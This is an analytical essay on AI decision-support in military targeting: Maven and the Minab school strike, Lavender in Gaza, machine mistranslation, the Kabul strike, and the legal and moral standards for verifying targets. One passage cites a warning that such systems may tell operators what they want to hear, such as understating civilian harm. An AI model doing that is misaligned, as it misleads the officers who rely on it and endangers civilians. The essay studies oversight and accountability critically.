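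Central Command has also been slow to learn from the strike. American analysts normally assess the damage from a notable strike in three stages, ending with a full review of the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The first two took less than a week. The third had not begun by early July, Cohen's sources said, and Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Either way, officers still choosing targets in Iran in July could not read a full account of what had gone wrong in the February strike.

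### What Maven did, and what its users thought it did

No public evidence shows that a language model wrote anything about the school or invented a fact about it. Claude was part of Maven at the time and, according to Albergotti, was used to scan and summarise documents. If it summarised the entry for Minab, it may have repeated the old label, but anyone else who trusted the database would have done the same. Just Security reports that officials have said an AI-assisted mapping system was unlikely to have caused the error.

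Maven as a whole may have played a larger part. The Washington Post reported that, during planning, Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. This goes further than CSIS's account, in which the software proposes ways to attack a target the user has already chosen. If the Post is right, Maven could have moved the school up the list without adding anything false to the school's file. A former senior defence official cautioned the Post against assuming this, because the United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades and the site was very probably already on one.

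Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain this expectation. But it could easily spread in a busy headquarters, because Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and people may assume it has also compared them. An officer who thinks the software has already checked for contradictions will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence is sound.

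At Minab, by the officials' account, people relied on a check that the software wasn't performing, which differs from the automation bias in the experiments, where people followed wrong advice. Training officers to be sceptical of what appears on the screen would not have helped much, because the mistake was about what was missing from it. They needed to know which checks Maven performed and which they had to do themselves.

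Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said there was no evidence against it and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract.

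Palantir's denial and the officials' criticism can both be true. A contract can make the government responsible for finding old data while the government's officers assume that the software does it, so nobody does.

CNN's reporting complicates the officials' account, because users who had alerts about old data should not have been waiting for Maven to supply them. The alerts may have belonged to another program, or the commanders who bypassed them may not have been the staff who trusted Maven. Better software would help officers who lacked a warning, but not commanders who had one and bypassed it.

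After the strike, Palantir added functions that review the underlying intelligence again, look for facts that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions have already caught some anomalies. They could have found the school if they had access to the analyst's note or a new satellite image, but with only the target database they would have found the same old label. Nobody has published how many bad targets the review misses, and officers may now be more inclined to assume that Maven has checked everything.

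Albergotti concludes from his sources that humans caused the disaster and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The first claim is well supported, because people wrote the label and left it in place. The second depends on the task. A model told to search the web for each target might well have found the school's website, whereas a model told to summarise the target database would have called the place a naval facility. His article also appeared in March, before officials described the misplaced trust in Maven. That trust was a human error too, but nobody could have made it without the software.

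### Lavender in Gaza

People produced the label for Minab, but in Gaza the Israeli military used software to produce labels. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

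The officers said that about two weeks into the war the army manually checked a sample of several hundred of these people, found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with the groups, and approved the list for general use. After that, sources said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the groups had no women in their military ranks.

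A 10 per cent error rate applied to 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. Unlike the 97 per cent accuracy in the second illustration, this rate covers only the people on the list. If the army sampled 300 people, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The army also judged errors by its own definition of a militant, which some of Abraham's sources considered too broad.

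According to the sources, the software confused fighters with police officers, civil defence workers and relatives who communicated in similar ways, and with people who had the same name or had acquired a fighter's old phone. The 20-second review could catch very few of these mistakes because it tested whether the target was male, and nearly all of the men in these groups would pass. For example, it would not catch the mistake if a fighter's phone had passed to his brother, though it would if the phone had passed to his sister.

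The check also did not cover where the man was. Sources described strikes on family homes after the intended target had left, because nobody had confirmed that he was there at the moment of the attack. Even when a man is labeled correctly, the information about his location can be hours out of date, and the bomb can then hit only the people still in the house.

Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, 20 reviewers working 12-hour days would have finished in less than four weeks. Ten minutes isn't long to decide whether somebody belongs to an armed group, but an officer could open some of the evidence in that time. If the sources are right about the time spent, the army could have done a slower review but did not require one.

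The Israeli military disputes the account. In a statement published by The Guardian, it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules.

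The two descriptions of the software may differ less than they seem to, because a database that cross-references sources can still produce a score. The accounts of the human check disagree more sharply. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender's predictions had to be confirmed with human intelligence. It said the requirement fell from two pieces of intelligence to one at the start of the war, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any. This suggests that a rule existed, contrary to the simplest version of the 20-second story, but that soldiers did not always follow it.

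Six officers described what they saw, and the Israeli military described what its orders require, but neither account shows how long a typical review took across the whole force. Only the system's own records could show that, and Israel has not released them. It would be a mistake to treat 20 seconds as the measured time for every strike in Gaza, or the written procedure as proof of what happened in practice.

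### A mistranslated word

Lavender sorts people and does not write text. An Associated Press investigation in February 2025 into Israel's use of American AI and cloud services reported the closest thing to a language-model error in the public record of these wars. Israeli intelligence used commercial software to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Staff could then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems.

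An Israeli intelligence officer told the agency that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the software mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade, and the person who verified the translation did not notice at first. People discussing money could have ended up on a target list. The officer said he caught the error because he happened to be there.

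The software misread a genuine source, as in claim 1. Checking the output against the source should catch this error, but the first attempt failed here. A link to the recording would not have helped a reviewer who didn't understand Arabic. The Arabic word was transcribed correctly, so even an Arabic speaker who had already read the Hebrew translation might think the caller meant a grenade launcher rather than a bill. To judge the word's meaning, a reviewer needs the rest of the conversation and preferably hasn't seen the machine's translation first.

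The same officer described a spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles, the only incriminating item in their files. Its Arabic title meant "finals", and it was an exam list naming at least 1,000 school pupils. The check was easy once somebody opened the document and recognised what it was. If the reviewer had only confirmed that a document existed, the pupils could have remained suspects.

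The New York Times reported in April 2025 on an Israeli chatbot, a language model built to search and analyse Arabic text. Officers said that it struggled with some modern slang and with English words written in Arabic letters, and that it sometimes returned pictures of pipes when they asked for guns. People who knew the dialects had to correct its work. Mistakes with slang are harder to catch than a wrong picture, because the person checking has to know the slang.

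The Israeli military says that its AI tools make intelligence more accurate and that people examine the results. The known examples can't settle whether this is true. A person caught both of the errors described to the Associated Press, which shows that human checks can work, but mistranslations that no one noticed could not have been reported. The officer in the first case was there by chance, so other errors may have been missed.

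No public account traces a particular death in Gaza to a sentence that a language model invented. The evidence is strongest for misread words, but even that comes mainly from what officers told reporters.

### Early Maven in Syria and Somalia

Finding out whether such tools increase or reduce harm requires studying many strikes rather than the few publicly known failures. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published on 18 November by Airwars in partnership with The Intercept, examines this question for the first years of Project Maven. It covers the use of computer vision, long before the system included Claude.

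Shabibi opens with an attack during the October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

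The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat is telling the truth, the fatal error concerned who was in it, which a vehicle detector can't determine. The software draws a box around an object on a screen, but the commander still has the harder task of working out who or what it is, with helicopters already overhead. Better detection can therefore lead to more mistaken attacks if it finds more things to shoot at and nobody gets better at identifying them.

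Maven's developers trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia before the models reached Baledogle Airbase there, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased as the United States introduced AI into its targeting, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm.

The number of American strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, but the date Maven arrived is public. Researchers therefore have to compare harm before and after that date. This can show whether harm rose after Maven arrived, but not that Maven caused the rise.

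In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived in Somalia, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of the country. US Africa Command announced about 35 strikes in 2017 and more than 60 in 2019. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Looser rules could lead to more civilian deaths with or without new software, and a military may also prefer to try out new software where the rules are looser.

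Even if each strike becomes less likely to harm civilians, the number of harmful strikes can rise if a force strikes more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force carries out 10 strikes a year and harms civilians in 20 per cent of them, which is two strikes. With new software it carries out 30 a year and harms civilians in 10 per cent, which is three. A supporter of the software could accurately cite the lower rate, and a critic could accurately cite the higher total.

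If there were more strikes because the government had already decided to fight harder, the rate is the fairer measure of the software. If the software itself made the additional strikes possible, the total should be counted among its effects. For Somalia, the looser rules point towards the first explanation, but Maven was meant to speed up targeting, so the second can't be dismissed.

A study could show how Maven affected civilians by comparing strikes in which officers used it with strikes in which they did not, in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon probably has the records needed. Until it releases them or lets an outsider study them, the Somalia analysis is best read as evidence against a confident claim that early military AI protected civilians. It is much weaker evidence that the AI endangered them.

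### The Kabul strike of 2021

A comparison also needs some idea of how people perform unaided, and they can fail badly. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and far more Afghans, and the strike team was looking for the next attacker.

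The team had intelligence that Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla. Ahmadi drove one, but so did many people in Kabul, so the match was weak evidence. The team followed him for about eight hours and saw men load containers into the car. It thought the containers held explosives, but they very probably held water. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". After reporters investigated, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed only civilians.

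No language model drafted the case against Ahmadi. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed the people involved for errors of execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The images were genuine and current, unlike the outdated record for Minab, but nobody had confirmed who the driver was. Video also showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss.

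The team spent eight hours on a single car, but the time did not help because they kept collecting images of the same man and fitting them to the same theory. Said recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the team's assumptions. The Pentagon later built up its civilian-harm teams in response to the strike, but Hegseth cut them before the war with Iran. No one from those teams reviewed the Minab site, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

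Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have horrific accidents but, he argues, fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Kabul makes the comparison appealing, because a program that prompted the team to check how common white Corollas are would have helped. But the case for self-driving cars rests on counts of accidents and miles driven, and militaries have published nothing similar for targeting, with or without AI. Albergotti adds that automation raises the possible number of strikes, so even a system with a lower error rate could kill more people by mistake.

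## What the law requires of those who verify a target

Lieutenant General Said found serious mistakes behind the Kabul strike but no violation of the law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. Both findings can be right, because an attacker can make a mistake without breaking that law. It limits what people may attack and how much harm they may do to civilians nearby, and it sets how hard they must try to get the facts right.

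### The rules and their sources

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed rules. The table applies them to the supposed drone workshop in the sample file.

| Rule | Articles | What it means for the sample file |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48 and 52(2) | The staff may attack the building only if it is a military objective. |
| Verification | 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide on the strike must do everything feasible to confirm that it is one. |
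| Doubt | 50(1) and 52(3) | If they are still in doubt, they must treat the building and the people in it as civilian. |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Even if it is a workshop, they may not strike if the expected harm to the clinic next door would be excessive compared with the military advantage. |
| Constant care | 57(1) | They must try to spare the townspeople throughout the operation, not only when somebody signs the order. |

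"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account, so attackers don't have to do everything they physically could. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) quotes a summary of the duty from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, so the duty begins well before anyone considers a particular target. The commander must also direct forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets.

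Article 52(3) of the Protocol presumes that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, are civilian when there is doubt. It doesn't specify how much doubt is needed. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the presumption only if substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the information. The target database listed the school in Minab as a naval facility, so a reviewer who believed the entry had no doubt. A language model causes the same problem when it turns an informant's "may have" into a plain statement. The presumption protects civilians only if somebody is already unsure, but the duty to verify applies even when the staff feel certain.

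The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined it. Customary law, the general practices that states accept as binding, applies to both countries. It includes distinction and proportionality, and Wolf thinks it probably also includes the duty to verify.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, tells commanders to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is a military objective, and to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. An earlier edition denied that customary law contained this presumption. The manual is the department's own guidance rather than a treaty, but it would be awkward for the Pentagon to argue that its officers may resolve doubts the other way. The presumption still depends on the information available, which may include false statements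 in a target file.

### Precautions before the officer sees the file

Most legal writing on AI decision-support systems is about the officer who approves the target, especially how much time and training that officer has. Wolf looks for precautions that other people can take earlier. He uses the published account of Lavender as his example, without assuming it is accurate.

He divides the work into stages. In legal qualification, somebody decides what kinds of people or objects the force may attack, such as workshops that supply the enemy with drones. In classification, the staff decide whether a particular building belongs to one of these kinds. Identification and location then confirm that the building in the sights is the one the staff classified.

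Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage of an attack, because a failure at any of them can kill the same civilians. He imagines a staff that establishes that a factory is a military objective, then wastes that work by ordering its pilots to fly so high that they can't tell it from civilian factories nearby. In a similar failure in 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building.

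In the sample file, claims 1, 4 and 5 concern classification, and claim 2 concerns location. Claim 3 concerns whether there is a clinic next door, which wouldn't make the drone workshop civilian but would matter for proportionality and for the choice of weapon and time of day. Wolf sees few signs that states intend to use AI for legal qualification. Language models make it harder to judge whether AI is being used this way, because a model that fills in the part of the file headed "why it may be attacked" is supplying part of the legal argument.

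Many decisions that determine how often the software is wrong come before any officer reviews a target. Developers choose the features it looks for, most of which are proxies. A uniform, for example, is good evidence that someone belongs to the enemy's forces, but it doesn't itself make them a lawful target. Where fighters wear no uniform, software may combine many weak clues, such as frequent changes of phone. In one of Wolf's invented examples, a person who shows all ten clues has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, and one who shows nine has a 75 or 80 per cent chance, depending on which is missing.

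Somebody also has to set the threshold for how close a match the software needs before it flags a person. In another of his examples, software that requires a full match is correct for 99 per cent of the people it flags, but misses half of the fighters. If it accepts a 90 per cent match, it finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. A commander who changes that threshold may affect more lives than an officer who spends a month approving individual names.

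On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible, and therefore compulsory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Wolf's first precaution is to measure how often the software wrongly flags civilians, because the value of every other precaution depends on that rate. Suppose a change to the software would halve the errors but delay its use. If 20 in 100 proposed targets are wrong, the change removes 100 mistakes from 1,000 proposals. If one in 100 is wrong, it removes only five, so the same delay is harder to justify.

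His framework suits a classifier better than a language model, because a language model can be right about the building and wrong about its neighbours. But a staff could measure errors separately for each type of claim. It could also look up every cited intercept automatically before the file reaches an officer. This check takes so little effort that a commander would struggle to call it infeasible.

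By the same reasoning, the law can require a commander to use software. If it was practicable to use software to compare old and new satellite images of every planned target before the Minab strike, failing to do so may have breached the duty.

### When it is reasonable to rely on a model

The law compares a commander with a reasonable commander who had the same information at the time, and disregards what came to light afterwards. That information has to include whatever a feasible check would have revealed, because otherwise a commander could avoid blame by not checking.

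In the first case, a staff knows its model's error rate and has time to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the model's files contain a material error and that checking each file for an hour finds 80 per cent of these errors. With 100 files and a free week, the staff can expect to find four of the five faulty files in 100 hours of work. A reasonable commander would order the check. The model's 95 per cent accuracy would be no defence for skipping it, because the duty depends on what else the staff could feasibly have done.

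After the check, about one faulty file remains among 96. If the staff had no other feasible way to find it, the resulting strike could be tragic and still not breach the duty to verify. But a low average error rate doesn't resolve a doubt about a particular building. A reviewer who has read the informant's actual words has reason to doubt claim 1, even if the other 95 files are sound.

If nobody knows the error rate, a commander has much less reason to rely on the output. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, says users need some way to assess a system's limits in the setting where they use it. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, the ICRC adds that relying solely on one system's output for a legal assessment "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". An analyst can still use the output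 to decide where to look.

A staff can estimate a model's error rate by checking 300 randomly chosen claims, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. If it finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. It would still need to check individual files, because even a 1 per cent error rate adds up over 20 claims. But a headquarters that had used a model for months could hardly claim that it lacked 15 hours for the test. The Pentagon changed models this autumn, and a headquarters would have to repeat the test after each such change.

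Time pressure can make a limited check reasonable. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, an officer who acts on one good image and a model's summary may well have done everything feasible. The case is harder when the attacker created the pressure. Suppose planners have 1,000 targets for the first day of a war and can properly check only 800 before the date their leaders have chosen.

The duty falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. The usual definition of "feasible" refers to the circumstances at the time without specifying who is responsible for them, so an attacker could argue that checking the other 200 was impossible. But the planners were not short of time until they set the date. They may have failed to do everything feasible even if an officer they left with 86 seconds for each file did all that was feasible in that time.

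The attacker's strongest argument is that delay would sacrifice surprise, a legitimate military consideration. Surprise matters a great deal for aircraft that could take off or commanders who could hide, but much less for a building, which the force could leave out of the first wave and strike two days later. The ICRC notes that armed forces recognise "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties. No treaty states a rule on self-imposed urgency, so the argument for waiting rests on the purpose of the duty to verify, and a government's lawyers could contest it.

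### Villar's argument that approval is not due care

In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, a legal essay from April 2026, Villar argues that an officer's signature does not show that anybody took due care. She thinks debates about military AI have concentrated on whether a person can step in (control) and neglected whether that person can assess if the attack is lawful (judgement).

The assessment depends on context. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so the officer needs to know what the person is doing at that moment. Software like Lavender finds correlations in data and turns them into a target profile for approval. Villar argues that the profile leaves out the circumstances that gave the data their meaning. In her view, even a conscientious officer can't exercise due care if they see only the profile, and their approval gives the system a legitimacy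 it hasn't earned. She does not want to ban AI from war, because software that only displays information leaves people free to make the assessment themselves.

The objection Davidovic faced applies here too, because commanders have always relied on what analysts select for them. No state considers it inherently unlawful for a colonel to act on an intelligence officer's two-page report. If approving a ready-made profile always ruled out due care, most strikes based on human intelligence would lack it too.

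However, a commander can reasonably rely on human reports under certain conditions. Intelligence services grade how reliable a source has been and how credible the information is. The colonel can call the analyst and ask what "may have" meant. The analyst knows the law, has a duty to apply it and may remember that the informant had a grudge against the workshop's owner. When these conditions are missing, as with a tip that nobody can trace, a reasonable commander looks for more evidence before ordering a strike.

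Villar's argument is therefore strongest against a system that shows an officer only a name and a score. It is weaker against a target file with sources the officer can open, because someone with the time and permission can still read the context. The sample file falls between the two because it displays information that a model has selected and reworded. Whether approving it amounts to due care depends on whether the officer could check the wording against the sources and did so.

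The ICRC raises a related worry about systems that merge several steps into one output. People used to make a judgement at each step, but now a single person may only decide whether to trust the system.

### Why a computed estimate can't settle proportionality

Before a strike, staffs estimate how many civilians it may kill, and software can help by modelling the blast and counting the people likely to be inside it. Critics accept the arithmetic but object to treating the result as an answer to the legal question of whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

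A predicted death toll isn't enough to answer that question, because there is no common measure for civilian lives and drone workshops. The rule leaves the comparison to the judgement of a reasonable commander acting in good faith. Estimates also tend to leave out harm that is difficult to count. If the blast destroys the clinic at night, the predicted death toll may be zero even though the town would lose its medical care.

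Critics also fear that if software reports that a strike is below a casualty limit, the staff may stop looking for ways to reduce the harm. The rules on precautions come first, so a staff should look for a smaller bomb or a better time to strike before asking whether the remaining harm is excessive.

An average can also hide uncertainty that someone could resolve. Suppose the software predicts an average of three civilian deaths for each of two strikes. At the first site, three watchmen live in the building. At the second, there is a 10 per cent chance that a clinic with 30 people inside is open next door, and nobody in it would survive. A drone flight could establish whether the clinic is open, so the staff planning the second strike have a feasible check to make before they consider proportionality.

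Estimates still let a staff compare weapons on the same basis and check recorded predictions against outcomes. Wolf goes further and wants commanders to quantify the factors on both sides when they decide which precautions are feasible. The critics' objection applies to him too, because lives saved and hours lost have no common unit. His comparison between 100 mistakes and five avoids this problem, because 100 is clearly worse when the delay is the same.

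### Who is responsible for a mistake

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Under a 1907 Hague convention that the United States has ratified, a state whose forces violate the laws of war may have to pay compensation. Holding a state responsible generally requires no proof of a guilty mind, and the state can't blame its software, because its own officials chose to use it.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake violates the law. On one view, an attack on a school breaches the rule of distinction regardless of what the attacker believed. On another, an attacker who took every feasible precaution and was still deceived has broken no rule. The disagreement matters little if the attacker was careless, because failing to verify the target is a breach on either view.

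The embassy bombing shows how much state and individual responsibility can differ. American databases still listed the embassy at an old address. The United States called the attack a mistake and paid $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. But a committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor recommended against a criminal investigation. It said that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that prosecutors should not pursue senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency.

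This reasoning is fair to each person, but it can leave nobody accountable for the result. If a model's output includes an intercept that never existed, and five people rely on it in good faith, the error began with the model, which a court cannot try.

A person commits a war crime only with the required state of mind, and international courts have applied different standards for it. The Yugoslav tribunal held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly, knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway, can be guilty. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have read this as excluding recklessness. Ordinary negligence, such as failing to notice the date on a survey, is not enough under either standard.

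A commander who orders a strike answers for that decision directly. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders also answer for crimes by subordinates if they knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinates were committing or about to commit them, and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so it may not apply if the subordinates honestly believed a false target file. If a commander knew that the model often invented sources and told the staff to stop opening the sources it cited, the issue would be the commander's own recklessness.

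### The UN mission's findings on Minab

In September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, concluded that the conduct at Minab was reckless, not merely negligent. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people.

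The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and found no information that anyone had used it for military purposes. Survivors said missiles hit the school twice, so the mission ruled out a stray missile aimed at the naval complex next door, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes*. The mission attributed the strike to the United States partly because no other party to the war has Tomahawk missiles.

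The mission found breaches of distinction and precaution. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that it also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal conviction requires. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

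An attack can be indiscriminate even when the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, if the attacker has not established what the building is. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* quotes the mission's finding that the United States struck the school while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Failing to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still military therefore went beyond negligence.

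Ynetnews also reports that the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Other press accounts of the mission's report don't mention this, and it fits poorly with the officials' story of an old database entry.

The finding of recklessness depends on what the people who approved the strike knew. Truthout reports that the mission cited statements and actions by President Trump and Hegseth that dismissed measures to protect civilians. These may show the leadership's attitude, but they are weak evidence of what an officer in Central Command knew about one building. The reported warnings about old intelligence, and the alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed, are stronger evidence.

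Even given those reports, commanders may have known that some entries were out of date without knowing which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 entries are old and that each old entry has a 5 per cent chance of describing what is now a civilian building. The commander can expect about ten such buildings, and the chance that there are none is 0.95^200, or less than 1 in 28,000. Yet any one old entry probably still describes a military target. A court that looked at each strike separately might therefore see a modest risk, while one that looked at the decision to launch all 1,000 strikes would see that somebody had accepted a near certainty of hitting civilian buildings. It seems fairer to judge the commanders who approved the whole plan by the overall risk, and an officer who handled one file by the risk of that strike.

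The passages of the report quoted in the press attribute recklessness to the United States as a whole, but a prosecutor would have to show what a particular person knew. The report is not legally binding, though courts could eventually use its findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and Hegseth has said that the United States would never target civilians.

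Less than a month after the strike, Orenstein (2026) had presented it as a failure of intelligence in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the targeting. He wrote that the law of armed conflict demands taking the strike seriously in order to learn, reform and prevent the next failure. The mission instead emphasizes a crime that has already happened. The two approaches are compatible, because the same failure to update a database can call for both reform and prosecution. They could conflict in practice if officers who fear charges refuse to explain what went wrong. When Orenstein first published his article, the public also knew less about the warnings on which a finding of recklessness would depend.

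### The talks on autonomous weapons

None of these rules mentions AI. The main attempt to write new ones concerns autonomous weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The experts had not settled whether it would be binding.

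The conference ended on 21 November without settling that either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had backed in a General Assembly committee the month before.

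About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision the other 127 parties support.

A binding treaty on these lines would probably not cover the sample file, because the experts' working description, which Villar quotes, is limited to systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A language model that drafts a file for an officer to approve falls outside that description. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 covers military AI more broadly and affirms that existing international law applies to it, but it sets no requirements for what a reviewer must see or how long a check should take.

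The draft requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" could still influence how governments think about decision support. It could also backfire. If strict rules applied only to weapons that act without a person, a state could avoid them by having a person give the same five-second approval that would satisfy Anthropic's restriction.

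## Moral judgement when the facts come from a model

A five-second approval can satisfy a rule that requires human judgement, but whether it has any moral value depends on what the judgement is for. People may want a human to approve strikes so that there are fewer mistakes, or so that someone can answer for the result. They may also think that an army owes the people it may kill the respect of having a human judge the decision.

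### What each purpose requires of the check

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) argued that the right arrangement for human control depends on its aim. If the aim is fewer mistakes, the human should be placed wherever tests show that a human helps most, which may not be at the end of the process. If the aim is responsibility, an army has more freedom in choosing who is responsible, and even an arbitrary choice can work if it is clear. But that person needs enough information to form a justified belief, or they may be able to plead ignorance. If the aim is dignity, most accounts require a human to be the last link in the chain leading to the death.

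Davidovic lists two further purposes of human control. One is to let the people affected consent to a decision or challenge it, which a town's residents can't do when the target file is secret. The other is to preserve trust in an institution, which may require only the appearance of control, and a five-second approval provides that.

The table applies the three main purposes to invented reviews of the sample file.

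| Review | Fewer mistakes | Someone answerable | Respect for those who may die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named officer approves the file in five seconds | No | On paper | No |
| A second model finds most of the false claims, and nobody reads the file | Yes | Only if the army names someone | No |
| Anonymous reviewers check every claim thoroughly | Yes | No | Yes |
| A named officer spends an hour on the sources but has no recent picture of the area | Some | Yes | Only for the people the officer knows about |

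The last column is the most disputed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes two claims about dignity. One is that nobody may reduce a person to an object in a calculation. The other is that accountable humans must make decisions about fundamental rights through deliberation. The 20-second check that Israeli sources described would violate both principles, even when the target was a fighter, because the officer mainly confirmed that the target was male.

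Respect for the people targeted can't be the only purpose of deliberation, since an army could deliberate solemnly about the wrong man. A sceptic could also object that the dead man gains nothing from an officer's hour of thought, and that artillery crews have never deliberated about each person they shelled. But respect is also a reason to get the facts right, because an officer can't weigh the lives of the clinic's patients while believing that nobody is there.

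### Reports that a commander can't verify

Commanders have always acted on reports they could not verify, and few people think this made their judgement worthless. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as the next step in a long transfer of work from operators to machines. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release the bombs. By the late 1990s, satellite guidance kits let a crew simply enter coordinates.

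A bomber crew given coordinates is a better precedent for people using a model's target file than the bombsight is. The crew relied on someone else's account of what stood at the coordinates. A bombsight could make a bomb miss a factory, but it could not lead anyone to believe that a school was a factory. The crew had some grounds for relying on the account if the person who gave it could answer questions, had a record of being right and would suffer for being wrong.

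An officer can also question a language model, as often as they like. But an analyst may remember why they wrote "workshop", whereas the model generates a new answer that may not describe how it produced the first one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that decision-support systems may also give operators the answers they want, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Human analysts do this too. The most useful questions to put to a model are those that produce something the officer can inspect, such as the informant's exact sentence.

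A model's accuracy can be known more precisely than a human source's. If an informant has been right in nine of ten reports, his long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 per cent to nearly 100. If a staff tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen claims and 9,000 are right, it knows the model's accuracy on such claims is between about 89 and 91 per cent. But the informant's reports may all have concerned the town in question, while the model's test may have covered different material. The supplier can also replace the model overnight, and the test results may not apply to the new one.

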